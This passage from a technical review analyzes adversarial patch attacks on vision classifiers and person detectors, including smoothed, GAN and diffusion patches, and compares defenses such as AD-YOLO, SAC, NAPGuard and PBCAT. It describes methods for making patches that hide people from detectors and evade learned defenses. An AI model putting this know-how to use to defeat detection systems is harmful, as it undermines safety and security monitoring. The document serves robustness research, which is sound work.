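*CBA* (2023) tried five weights from 0 to 150 for a smoothing penalty on patches meant to hide 18 scaled-down aircraft from a detector. With little or no penalty, the patches lost much of their effect when printed and photographed. A very large penalty weakened the attack by oversimplifying the pattern. A weight of 1.5 was the best compromise, so some smoothing can make a printed patch stronger.

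A low-pass filter is stricter because it removes fine detail completely. Throughout the attack, Metzen and colleagues convert the patch into its spatial frequencies, delete those above a cutoff and convert it back. For 64-by-64-pixel images, the cutoff was 12, probably in cycles per image. If so, the filter would delete any pattern that repeats more often than about every 5 pixels. Alternating stripes 3 pixels wide would survive because they repeat every 6 pixels.

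Filtering the patches weakened the attack on the undefended classifier by only 4 points of accuracy. It weakened the attack more on the undefended traffic-light detector, where average precision was 16 percent with filtered patches and 9 percent with unfiltered ones. Filtered patches also hid fewer real lights, reducing recall from 47 to 43 percent, while unfiltered patches reduced it to 37 percent.

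A third option is to optimize a coarse grid of colors and enlarge it so that each cell becomes a flat block. This gives the attacker far fewer values to choose, but the next experiment suggests that it doesn't necessarily weaken the attack much.

### Face masks with a color grid

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, tested whether Defense against Occlusion Attacks protects face classifiers from patches unlike those used in training. Two of them had helped to develop that defense, which trains a classifier on rectangles filled with pixel-optimized content. They applied it to five networks that each recognized 100 people, and ran three attacks of 200 steps on each network:

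- Eyeglass frames, optimized pixel by pixel.
- Stickers on the cheeks and forehead, also optimized pixel by pixel, covering about 20 percent of the image.
- A face mask with a grid of 8 by 16 colors. The grid is enlarged to 80 by 160 pixels, which makes each cell a block of 10 by 10, and then bent to fit the face.

The mask has 384 adjustable values (128 cells with three color channels each), about 1 percent as many as a pixel-optimized patch of that size. The table gives attack success rates, the share of faces the network got wrong.

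| Network | Frames, undefended | Stickers, undefended | Masks, undefended | After patch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 99% | 98% | 100% | Frames and stickers below 30%, masks above 70% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | Masks 24%, frames and stickers higher |
| ArcFace18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Masks above 70% |
| ArcFace50 | 99% | 94% | 99% | Masks above 70% |
| ArcFace101 | 98% | 95% | 99% | Masks above 70% |

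Tong and colleagues conclude that the defense fails against the masks on most networks. VGGFace looks like a clear example of a texture shortcut, since training protected it from two kinds of pixel-optimized patch but not from large blocks of color.

But the masks differ from the training rectangles in size as well as texture. Before it is bent to fit the face, the grid covers about 26 percent of the image, while the rectangles that Wu and colleagues used in training covered about 10 percent. The accuracy of their patch-trained face classifier was 81 percent when pixel-optimized squares covered 20 percent of the image, but 24 percent when they covered 25 percent. An attack success rate above 70 percent is therefore about what one would expect from a patch the size of the mask, whatever its texture. The accuracy figures also fit the result for the stickers, which cover 20 percent of the image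 and succeeded less than 30 percent of the time.

A mask also differs in position because it always covers the nose and mouth. The experiment did not test a plain mask, so it is unclear how much of the error came from covering them.

The masks may also have been the stronger attack from the start. Success rates without a defense are all too close to 100 percent to show a difference in strength, but one appeared in a harder test, where a single pattern had to work on 20 faces at once. Masks fooled the undefended VGGFace network 56 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for frames and 9 percent for stickers. On ArcFace101, the figures were 67, 2 and 0 percent.

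The FaceNet results fit neither explanation. Training reduced the masks' success rate from 100 to 24 percent but helped considerably less against frames and stickers. If the defense only taught networks to discount fine texture, the masks should have remained the most effective attack. If size were decisive, they should have done more harm than the much smaller frames. The optimization of the masks against FaceNet may simply have got stuck, but the results don't settle this.

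The simplest way to separate the effect of texture from those of area and position would be to optimize a mask pixel by pixel in the same region. If a patch-trained network withstood that mask but failed against the coarse grid, the amount of the face covered would explain little of the failure.

### Filtered patches against patch-trained models

The tests by Metzen and colleagues avoid most of these problems, because their filtered patches have the same size and range of positions as the unfiltered ones. The table gives the results for their classifiers as retained effects. (These are approximate because the attacker made new patches for each classifier.)

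| Training | Patches that start as noise | Patches that start as images | Low-pass filtered patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Meta adversarial training, noise start | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Meta adversarial training, image start | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Training on patches that started as noise removed nearly all the harm from new patches of the same kind, but only about a third of the harm from filtered ones.

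They also tried four other changes to meta adversarial training, always starting the training patches as images: one attack step instead of five, no choice among candidate patches, no target classes, and replacing each stored patch completely after every update. In all four, accuracy against filtered patches was within 3 points of accuracy against patches that started as noise. When the training patches started as noise, the gap was 30 points. The starting point seems to matter far more for this weakness than the other training details.

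Smoothness may matter less than it appears to. Against the classifier with universal adversarial training, unfiltered patches that started as images did slightly more harm than filtered ones. At least some of the filtered attacks on the traffic-light detector also started from image crops, so part of the filter's apparent effect could come from starting with an image. These classifiers may have been vulnerable to any patch that did not begin as noise, whether or not it was smooth.

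One traffic-light detector trained on a single stored patch, which started as noise and was improved one step at a time. Its average precision was 41 percent on clean images and 40 percent against patches that started as noise, but filtered patches lowered it to 17 percent, almost as low as the undefended detector's 16 percent. The retained effect is 0.03 for the noisy patches and 0.96 for the filtered ones. Model B in the nine-region example shows the same pattern.

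Training with ten stored patches instead of one raised the detector's score against filtered patches to 27 percent, and using three attack steps instead of one raised it further to 35 percent. More varied and stronger training patches thus removed most of the weakness, even though every patch still started as noise.

As with the classifiers, a poor attack search could produce the same numbers. Attacks that started from noise failed against all the trained detectors. Those that started from image crops failed in most settings but occasionally did considerable damage. Filtered attacks succeeded in many settings.

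One possible test is to add fine grain to a filtered patch that fools the trained model. The grainy patch must still fool an undefended model for the test to be valid. If the trained model relies on a texture shortcut, the grain should help it recognize and discount the patch. If the earlier attack failed only because its search was poor, the grainy patch should still fool the trained model.

No similar test seems to exist for patches optimized with a total variation penalty. Such a test would be useful because many physical attacks use this penalty, and because the penalty allows some fine detail if that detail makes the patch much more effective.

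### Frequency bias after training on whole-image noise

Researchers have studied frequency more thoroughly in models trained against faint noise over the whole image than in models trained against patches. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) found that harmful low-frequency noise is abundant and proposed using it against defenses that filter out high frequencies.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, then tested the best defenses from a 2017 competition, all of which relied on an ImageNet classifier with whole-image adversarial training. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels, and one version could use only the lowest 18 percent of the frequency components. Against this version, the adversarially trained classifier was about as vulnerable as an undefended one, and the competition's winning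 defense added no protection.

Sharma and colleagues also restricted the noise to the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and all of these attacks did worse than the low-frequency attack. The low-frequency attack therefore did not succeed just because it had fewer values to search. The patch experiments lack a similar control, which would help to check whether the filter simply makes the search easier.

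The weakness did not appear in a classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small images, which can contain only a limited range of frequencies. But Mądry and colleagues also trained their classifier against a stronger, multi-step attack, while the ImageNet classifier was trained with one-step noise. If the stronger attack explains the difference, the result would be similar to that for the traffic-light detector, where more attack steps also reduced the weakness.

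Training can also change which frequencies a model uses to recognize ordinary objects. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, report that l-infinity-trained models do better on high-frequency images and worse on low-frequency ones. This sounds like a bias toward fine detail, but the comparison is with models trained under an l2 limit, which restricts the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel value. A comparison with ordinary training looks different:

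| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy with only fine detail left | Accuracy with fine detail removed | Accuracy by shape when texture conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.7% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
| l2 adversarial | 26.2% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| l-infinity adversarial | 30.7% | 38.5% | 43.1% |

The last column is for images such as an elephant with a lion's skin, where "elephant" counts as correct. Both kinds of adversarial training made the network worse at using fine detail and much more likely to go by shape. Although the l-infinity-trained network relied more on shape than the ordinary one, it was slightly worse at recognizing blurred images, which lack fine detail.

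An attacker has more reason to use low frequencies against a model that depends less on fine detail. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found that noise made for an adversarially trained model contained more low-frequency content than noise made for an ordinary one. Yin and colleagues had found the same.

These studies are only suggestive for patch training, because faint noise covers the whole image and leaves no separate region for the model to discount. A model trained on such noise might become less sensitive to fine detail everywhere, while a patch-trained model could keep using fine detail in the object and discount it only where it looks like a patch.

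Metzen and colleagues also trained the same kind of network against universal whole-image noise of up to 20 brightness levels, and the low-frequency weakness disappeared. With meta adversarial training from a noise start, accuracy was 42 percent against both filtered and unfiltered noise, and with universal adversarial training it was 23 percent against both. Classifiers trained against patches with either method did much worse against filtered patches than against patches that started as noise.

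## Naturalistic patches from generative models

Unlike a smooth patch, a naturalistic patch may have plenty of fine detail, such as the fur in a picture of a dog. It differs from a typical training patch in color, shape and texture all at once, so it can reveal shortcuts that have little to do with fine detail.

Most of the evidence comes from add-on defenses, which find patches and remove them before the image reaches the detector. Many of these defenses learn to recognize patches by training on examples. Their results show how well such learning carries over to new patches, but a detector adversarially trained against patches may learn something else.

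### Searching among pictures

Hu and colleagues made their dog patch with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that distinguishes generated images from real photographs. The attack adjusts the generator's input, so each step replaces one picture of a dog with a slightly different one.

The generator trained on random numbers centered on zero, so the attack controls how realistic the patch looks by limiting how far the generator's inputs can be from zero. Hu and colleagues made five patches with different limits and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The less natural patches reduced detection more. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because detectors have learned to ignore most things in ordinary photographs, and a more natural patch looks more like those things.

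Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, used a diffusion model instead. This kind of model learns to remove noise from images, and can turn pure noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. Their attack works as follows:

1. Generate a picture from a prompt, for example of a dog.
2. Add noise to it, about halfway to pure noise.
3. Remove the noise in three steps with the same prompt, which gives a slightly different picture.
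4. Paste this picture onto the people in a batch of photographs and run the detector. The loss combines the detector's highest confidence in a person with a total variation penalty, and the attack minimizes it.
5. Trace the gradient back through the noise removal and adjust the stored picture.
6. Return to step 2.

With too little noise in step 2, the pictures hardly vary and the results resemble the GAN patches, while too much noise makes the gradient vanish. The prompt keeps the patch looking natural. When Lin and colleagues dropped the prompt after the first picture, the patch worked about as well (average precision was 8.2 percent instead of 8.5) but no longer looked natural.

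In a survey of 114 people, the diffusion patches were rated natural in 69 percent of votes, compared with 14 percent for GAN patches and 3 percent for the patches of Thys and colleagues. GAN patches scored much higher in Hu and colleagues' own surveys, at 63 to 75 percent for the examples they show. People's judgments probably depend on which other images they see.

### The cost in attack strength

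The table gives each detector's average precision with four kinds of patch. A lower score means a stronger attack, and every detector scores 100 percent on clean images. The standard patch is a single noisy-looking patch that, according to Lin and colleagues, targeted YOLOv2. Each GAN or diffusion patch targeted the detector in its row.

| Detector | Gray card | Standard patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
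|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 2.7% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 22.5% | 34.9% | 28.5% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 12.9% | 22.6% | 14.5% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The fairest comparison is on YOLOv2, which all three optimized patches targeted. Making the patch look natural weakened the attack there by about 9 points. The standard patch was at a disadvantage on the other detectors because it was transferred to them, but it still did more damage than the GAN patch in every case and more than the diffusion patch in three of five.

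Naturalistic patches fell much further behind the standard patch when transferred between detectors. Averaged over nine detectors, the standard patch reduced average precision to 20 percent, while the diffusion patch for YOLOv2 reduced it to 41 percent. A diffusion patch that targeted all nine at once reduced it to 32 percent.

The choice of picture also matters. GAN patches made to attack YOLOv4-tiny lowered average precision to 9 percent when they showed a dog, 25 percent when they showed a peacock, and 34 to 40 percent when they showed anime faces. When Hu and colleagues required the dog patch to withstand rotation, creases, blur and several other changes at once, average precision was 60 percent, close to the 65 percent with the gray card. They suspect that the generator's range of pictures was too limited to include a patch that met all these demands.

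YOLOv2 scored 63 percent with an unoptimized generated picture and 12 percent with the optimized diffusion patch, so the damage comes from the optimization rather than the picture as such. Naturalistic patches can therefore carry a strong adversarial signal, but an experimenter can't assume that any particular one does.

### Teaching a detector to name the patch

In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) explicitly trained a detector to recognize patches. The detector, AD-YOLO, is YOLOv2 with a "patch" class added to its last layer. When a person carries a patch, the training labels mark both the person and the patch, so the detector learns to report two overlapping objects.

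They collected the training patches over several rounds:

1. Train an ordinary YOLOv2 and optimize patches against it.
2. Add these patches to the training images, retrain the detector, and optimize new patches against the result.
3. Repeat until there are four detectors, one ordinary and three with patch adversarial training.
4. Attack each detector from five different starting points and save ten patches along the way, for a total of 4 * 5 * 10 = 200.

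Patches looked very different across detectors but fairly similar for the same detector. This is some evidence that attacking a changing model produces new-looking patches, although every patch came from the same pixel-by-pixel method.

Ji and colleagues trained AD-YOLO on 160 of the patches. Its average precision for people was 79.7 percent on the training images and 77.8 percent on images with new people and the other 40 patches. This small drop is weak evidence of how AD-YOLO would handle unfamiliar patches. If they split the collection at random, most of the 40 would closely resemble training patches from the same attack run.

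They also optimized a new patch against each detector:

| Detector | Clean images | New patch for this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 88.1% | 33.9% |
| Patch adversarial training, three rounds | 86.4–87.5% | 56.4–61.7% |
| AD-YOLO | 86.9% | 80.3% |

(The clean figures for the patch-trained detectors come from a slightly different test.)

Training the detector to label patches seems to have worked far better than patch adversarial training, but the attack may have been poorly suited to AD-YOLO. It minimized objectness, and because AD-YOLO treats patches as objects, the attack had to hide both the patch and the person. An attacker who only wanted to hide the person could have targeted the "person" score instead.

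Li and colleagues later found almost no benefit from AD-YOLO. They used Faster R-CNN and optimized standard patches with each defense in place. AP50 was 39.0 percent with AD-YOLO and 37.3 percent with no defense. The two studies used different detectors and attacks, and it is unclear which difference matters most, but Ji and colleagues' 80 percent is not a general result.

### Patches the defense has not seen

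Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how well patch recognition carries over to new patches. They passed images through a ready-made network and trained a simple classifier on its internal features to detect whether an image contained a patch. In each of ten runs, they trained the classifier on clean images and images with a single patch, then tested it with that patch or with nine others.

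The best combination of network and classifier was 99.3 percent accurate on the familiar patch with photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset, and 99.0 percent with ImageNet photographs. On unfamiliar patches, a different combination did best, with accuracies of 79.9 and 76.9 percent. It had averaged about 97 percent on familiar COCO patches. The types of classifier that did best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

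All ten patches came from Pintor and colleagues' ImageNet-Patch collection, targeted the same three classifiers, and were not required to look natural. A new patch from the same source was therefore enough to cause a large drop in accuracy, though training on a single patch is an extreme case. The patches also differed in how well training on one worked against the others. Training on one particular patch gave about 85 percent accuracy on the other nine, and standard changes to the training images, such as blanking out random squares, made little difference to this.

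In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues tried to improve recognition of naturalistic patches. They argue that a patch's harmful effect comes mainly from its high frequencies, and that naturalistic patches are hard to find because their high frequencies resemble those of the surroundings. Their defense makes two additions to a YOLOv5 detector whose only class is "patch".

During training, the network also receives a sharpened copy of each image, which makes the high frequencies of the patch and its surroundings more alike. Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its neighbors, so in a single row, for example, a pixel of 0.5 between two pixels of 0.4 becomes 0.7. A penalty keeps the network's internal features for the original and sharpened images similar. When the defense is in use, a filter slightly blurs regions with strong low-frequency content so that natural detail distracts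 less from the patch.

The table gives AP50 for finding the patch itself, not the person.

| Patch | AD-YOLO, retrained | Patch detector without additions | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Thys and colleagues) | 47.7% | 87.8% | 97.0% |
| AdvCloak, conspicuous clothing patch | 10.3% | 59.9% | 92.2% |
| GAN | 34.0% | 68.0% | 88.3% |
| Diffusion | 40.5% | 54.5% | 98.7% |
| Cartoon-like | 17.7% | 36.2% | 86.1% |

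Nearly all of the improvement came from the sharpened training images; the blurring alone added about 1 point on naturalistic patches. Sharpened copies also make the training images more varied, so this does not establish that high frequencies were the problem. The difficulty was not specific to natural-looking patches either, because AD-YOLO did worst on AdvCloak, which does not look natural.

AD-YOLO also did worse than the plain patch detector in every row. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to AD-YOLO's many other classes, which make it harder for the model to learn what patches look like. If they are right, a detector that also has to find ordinary objects may learn a less precise patch cue than a separate patch detector would.

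### The 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of defenses. They used 13 attacks against 11 detectors to produce 94 types of patch, and pasted each type into 1,000 photographs. Eight of the attacks targeted every detector, which gave 88 types, and the other five attacks gave the remaining six. Most of the attacks were designed to hide people from the detector.

They tested 11 defenses. Two were certified, and the other nine were add-ons that mark a suspected patch and fill it in. They used even AD-YOLO this way, with its "patch" boxes as masks. The attacker knew the detector but not the defense, except in a separate experiment.

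Across all hiding attacks, the undefended detectors had an AP50 of 31 percent, compared with 93 percent on clean images. The best defense was NutNet with 77 percent, followed by PAD and NAPGuard with 76. AD-YOLO reached 63 percent. Segment and Complete (SAC), a network that learns from example patches to mark which pixels belong to a patch, reached 61. In a separate test of the certified defenses, with one to three patches per image, those defenses scored 68 to 71 percent, while PAD and NutNet scored above 80.

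SAC raised AP50 from 33.89 to 52.37 percent on standard patches. It made almost no difference on naturalistic patches generated by GANs, where AP50 was 73.48 percent without SAC and 73.47 percent with it.

Without a defense, the GAN patches lowered the detectors' scores by only about 19 points, compared with 59 for the standard patches, so the defenses had much less damage to undo. Retained effects account for this difference. The ones below use each defense's average score on clean images, and are approximate because Zheng and colleagues do not specify which detectors their results for individual attacks cover.

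| Patch | Undefended AP50 | SAC | AD-YOLO | NAPGuard | DIFFender | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Thys and colleagues) | 33.9% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| T-SEA, designed to transfer | 36.6% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| TC-EGA, expandable texture | 44.4% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GAN | 73.5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
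| Diffusion | 71.2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

SAC, AD-YOLO and NAPGuard all learned from example patches, and all three did worse on naturalistic patches than on the others. PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings in meaning and pattern, while NutNet learns to reconstruct clean images and removes whatever it reconstructs badly. Neither learned from patches, and both worked about as well on naturalistic patches as on the rest. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to find patches, fits this pattern less well, since it failed against GAN patches but only partly failed against diffusion ones.

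The weakness of the naturalistic patches can't explain SAC's result. PAD raised AP50 to 83 percent with GAN patches and 85 percent with diffusion patches, so at least 10 to 13 points were recoverable, and SAC recovered almost none. SAC also failed to find the naturalistic patches. The overlap between its masks and the actual patches was 21 percent for standard patches, 0.1 percent for GAN patches and 1.3 percent for diffusion patches.

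Lin and colleagues tested SAC only against strong patches. On YOLOv2, SAC raised average precision from 2.7 to 24.5 percent with the standard patch and from 12.1 to 16.3 percent with the GAN patch. With the diffusion patch, it stayed at 11.6 percent. They suggest that SAC fails because it was trained on noisy patches. Together, the two studies are good evidence that SAC relies on the look of its training patches, a texture shortcut in the broad sense.

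NAPGuard's result is more surprising. Zheng and colleagues trained it on the dataset from its own paper, which includes GAN and diffusion patches. It had scored 99 percent AP50 at finding the diffusion patches in that dataset, but in the benchmark it raised the detectors' AP50 with such patches only from 71 to 74 percent. The two scores measure different things, and finding patches accurately did not guarantee good protection in the benchmark. But NAPGuard's masks also overlapped much less with the diffusion patches (35 percent) than with standard ones (65 percent), so new diffusion patches were evidently harder for it to find.

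Defenses that do not learn from patches also have weaknesses. In tests with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them, the same kind of error that Model B makes with the tweed coat. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to PAD. It cuts an image into small overlapping squares and treats clusters of squares that differ from the rest as patches, whether or not they look natural. This rule could also flag a harmless object that is unlike anything else in the scene.

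### Frequency or data distribution

Zheng and colleagues also investigated why naturalistic patches evade defenses. If Wu, Wang and colleagues are right about high frequencies, naturalistic patches should differ from other patches in their amount of high-frequency content, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference between the frequency histograms of the two kinds of patch.

They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance. This measure passes two sets of images through an image-recognition network and compares the averages and the spread of the resulting features. For a single feature with means m1 and m2 and standard deviations s1 and s2, the distance is

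(m1 - m2)^2 + (s1 - s2)^2

If one set has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. The full version does the same for many features at once and accounts for their correlations.

The standard, T-SEA and TC-EGA patches were close to one another by this measure, and the GAN and diffusion patches were farther from them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that naturalistic patches evade defenses because they come from a different data distribution, not because of their high frequencies.

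Distance from familiar patches predicted evasion better than natural appearance did. The TC-EGA patches for YOLOv2 do not look natural, but they were unusually far from the other patches and also got past NAPGuard and AD-YOLO.

The evidence against frequency is weaker than it seems. The usual total variation penalty may already have made the standard patches in this comparison fairly smooth, and patches trained without it might have differed more from the naturalistic ones. A frequency histogram also ignores how the content is arranged. Dog fur and colored swirls can have equal amounts of fine detail but affect a network very differently.

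"Data distribution" is also a very broad explanation. The distance is computed from features that respond to texture, color and shape, so a large distance shows that a network represents the patches differently, but not which difference matters. A defense that had learned a particular texture would fail in the same way. The result is therefore evidence against a shortcut based on the amount of fine detail, but it is consistent with a shortcut based on more specific patterns.

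### Retraining on more kinds of patches

If the defenses fail because the patches are unfamiliar, training on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defenses on their new dataset and held out two kinds of clothing patch, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, for testing. The table gives AP50 for people before and after retraining.

| Test patch | In the training data? | SAC | AD-YOLO | NAPGuard |
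|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Yes | 70.0% → 76.9% | 72.9% → 78.5% | 79.0% → 85.4% |
| Diffusion | Yes | 68.5% → 76.5% | 69.3% → 76.8% | 71.4% → 85.7% |
| AdvCloak | No | 4.2% → 71.3% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 52.2% → 73.2% |
| AdvTshirt | No | 34.3% → 64.5% | 8.2% → 37.5% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

SAC improved on AdvCloak even though it had never trained on that kind of patch. The results also depended on the retraining dataset. After retraining on the smaller *NAPGuard* dataset, SAC scored 63.2 percent on AdvCloak and 45.1 percent on AdvTshirt. Retraining on Apricot, an older collection with 60 patches but only about 1,000 images, made NAPGuard worse on both.

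AD-YOLO gained only 4 points on AdvCloak, while SAC gained 67 from the same data. AD-YOLO did gain 29 points on AdvTshirt, so it learned something general. Its many other classes may have limited it here as well, but Zheng and colleagues do not test this.

These results do not show whether a defense trained on other kinds of patches would work against naturalistic ones. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt are both conspicuous, and the test images apparently contained the same GAN and diffusion patches as the training images. A better test would exclude all naturalistic patches from retraining and then measure the defense's performance on them.

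A defense trained on more varied patches still has to recognize a patch to stop it. It recognizes a wider range, but an attacker can search for a patch outside that range. When Li and colleagues optimized standard patches with the defenses in place, AP50 was 57.1 percent with SAC and 47.0 percent with NAPGuard, compared with 37.3 percent undefended. These defenses were not the retrained versions, but the results show how much protection can disappear when the attacker takes the defense into account.

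### What this implies for patch-trained detectors

SAC has to mark the patch, so it needs a cue that separates patches from everything else. A detector adversarially trained on patches only has to find the person, so it may or may not learn such a cue. SAC's failure on naturalistic patches makes a texture shortcut plausible in such a detector, but doesn't show that one exists.

There is little direct evidence on how patch-trained models handle naturalistic patches. Vax-a-Net did about equally well against patches optimized pixel by pixel and somewhat more natural ones, but even the more natural patches were not realistic pictures, and its models were classifiers. Li and colleagues report that naturalistic patches made for other models had almost no effect on their patch-trained detector, PBCAT. But such patches often transfer poorly even to undefended detectors. For example, an ordinary Faster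 R-CNN scored 52 percent against the diffusion patch made for YOLOv2 and 67 percent against an unoptimized picture.

None of the studies in this section re-optimized naturalistic patches against a detector that had undergone patch adversarial training. The detectors of Ji and colleagues would be a good place to start testing this, because AD-YOLO and the three patch-trained versions share a design and learned from related patches, but only AD-YOLO was trained to label the patch. If naturalistic patches defeated AD-YOLO but not the others, then the others probably learned something broader than patch recognition from patch adversarial training.

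Varying the constraint that keeps the GAN attack's patches realistic would make this test more informative. An experimenter could loosen it step by step, re-optimize a patch at each setting, and compare the damage with that of an unoptimized picture of the same subject. Less natural patches should do more damage to an undefended detector, as Hu and colleagues found. A detector with a texture shortcut might show the opposite trend, with the retained effect highest for the most natural patches and falling as patches begin to resemble those used in training.

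## Adding whole-image noise to patch training

PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training), Li and colleagues' method, trains a detector on patches and faint whole-image noise at the same time. It is meant to protect against both patches and adversarial clothing, whose pattern covers most of the wearer's body. A detector that ignored everything under such a pattern could use little besides the wearer's head, hands and outline. PBCAT detectors still find many of these people, which suggests they have learned something other than occlusion invariance.

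### How PBCAT alters a training image

PBCAT trains on COCO photographs of 80 kinds of object. For each image, it does the following:

1. Give each object a 50 percent chance of carrying a patch. For an object that gets one, pick a random point near the center of its box and mark out a square there. The side of the square is 0.28 times the box's diagonal.
2. Divide the square into 64 sub-patches, 8 by 8.
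3. Compute the gradient of the loss at every pixel and average its size within each sub-patch. Keep the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages, where small changes affect the loss most.
4. Change the pixels in those sub-patches in the direction that raises the loss, 8 brightness levels at a time and by at most 64 levels in total.
5. Add noise of up to 4 levels to every pixel of the image.
6. Train the detector on the result, with the correct boxes and labels.

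Suppose a person's box measures 50 by 120 pixels. Its diagonal is 130 pixels, so the square is about 37 pixels wide, and the half that PBCAT keeps covers about 11 percent of the box. Li and colleagues test with the standard patch of Thys and colleagues, whose side is 0.2 times the diagonal. Here that is 26 pixels, so the patch covers about the same area, but in one piece.

Choosing sub-patches by gradient saves much computation. Li and colleagues calculate that Defense against Occlusion Attacks would need n * (t + k) passes through the network per training step, for n objects, t candidate positions and k attack steps. With 10 objects, 30 positions and 20 attack steps, that is 500 passes. PBCAT needs only one per step, because the same pass supplies the gradients for the pixels and the weights. It trains on each batch eight times in a row and carries the patch and noise over from one step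 to the next.

### A shortcut through the patch's position

Attacks on detectors usually put the patch at the same place in every box and scale it to the box. A detector trained on such images could learn a shortcut and locate people by their patches. If a patch always sits at the center of the box and its side is always 0.2 times the box's diagonal, the detector can infer from a 26-pixel patch where the box is centered and that its diagonal is 130 pixels. A detector that used this shortcut would score well in any test with the same placement.

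PBCAT's random placement breaks the link between the patch's center and the box's center. The size of the square still depends on the box's diagonal, though dropping half of the sub-patches makes that size harder to judge. The patches also appear only on objects, so they still signal that an object is present, the cue that Bayer and colleagues' detectors seem to have learned. Leaving about half of the objects without a patch weakens this cue but does not remove it.

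Li and colleagues do not compare random placement with fixed placement, so it is unclear how much the precaution matters. PBCAT shows no obvious leak when tested with re-optimized standard patches, since its AP50 is 77.6 percent with them and 95.4 percent without. But an adaptive attack would tend to avoid any pattern that helps the detector, so a test with the training patches would be more likely to reveal a leak.

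### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues tested each version of the detector Faster R-CNN against three attacks, re-optimizing every attack for each version. One attack is the standard patch, and the other two are clothing patterns. AdvTexture repeats a pattern all over the cloth, so part of it is visible from any angle. AdvCaT restricts the pattern to camouflage shapes in four colors. For both, they rendered a 3D model of a person wearing the clothes onto background photographs. The table gives AP50 for people.

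| Training | Standard patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Whole-image noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

(Li and colleagues give the AdvTexture score for full PBCAT as 60.2 percent in their main comparison but 63.3 percent in the table that separates the method's parts.)

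In PBCAT, training on patches alone gave no protection, even against patches. But patch adversarial training clearly helped Ji and colleagues' YOLOv2 detectors against new patches, so the failure is not general. PBCAT's training patches may be too weak on their own because they change the pixels by only a limited amount.

Noise alone raised the score against standard patches by 19 points, although the detector had never trained on a patch. Whole-image noise contains no patches to recognize or discount, so lower sensitivity to small changes explains this gain better than either occlusion invariance or a texture shortcut. (The noise-only detector was a ready-made one with its own training settings, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.)

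Adding square patches to the noise helped against standard patches but apparently hurt against the two kinds of clothing, where scores were 6 and 20 points lower than with noise alone. So part of what the detector learned from the squares was specific to patches. Selecting sub-patches by gradient more than made up for this loss. None of the ten add-on defenses in the same comparison scored above 6 percent against either kind of clothing.

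Noise training protected two other detectors less well than PBCAT did. FCOS, a single-stage detector, scored 53.9 percent against standard patches with ordinary training, 29.9 percent with noise training and 58.0 percent with PBCAT, so noise training made it considerably more vulnerable. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored close to zero against both kinds of clothing after noise training, but 16.8 and 56.8 percent after PBCAT. PBCAT therefore teaches detectors something that noise training alone does not.

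Noise training also has a mixed record with classifiers. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), the attacker optimized rectangles up to 11 pixels wide on 32-by-32-pixel images. As the rectangles grew, two common forms of whole-image adversarial training eventually did no better than ordinary training.

### Changing the size and shape of the patches

If PBCAT taught occlusion invariance, training on larger patches should help a detector cope with larger covered areas, such as clothing. Li and colleagues varied the size of the square as well as the number and choice of sub-patches.

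| Training patches | Standard patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 sub-patches, top half by gradient | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| 64 sub-patches, random half | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| 64 sub-patches, top 30 percent | 51.3% | 43.7% | 52.6% |
| 64 sub-patches, top 70 percent | 63.0% | 19.0% | 43.7% |
| Individual pixels, top half | 67.4% | 20.4% | 59.4% |
| 16 sub-patches, top half | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
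| 16 sub-patches, square 1.5 times as wide | 80.4% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| 16 sub-patches, square twice as wide | 63.4% | 24.6% | 43.6% |

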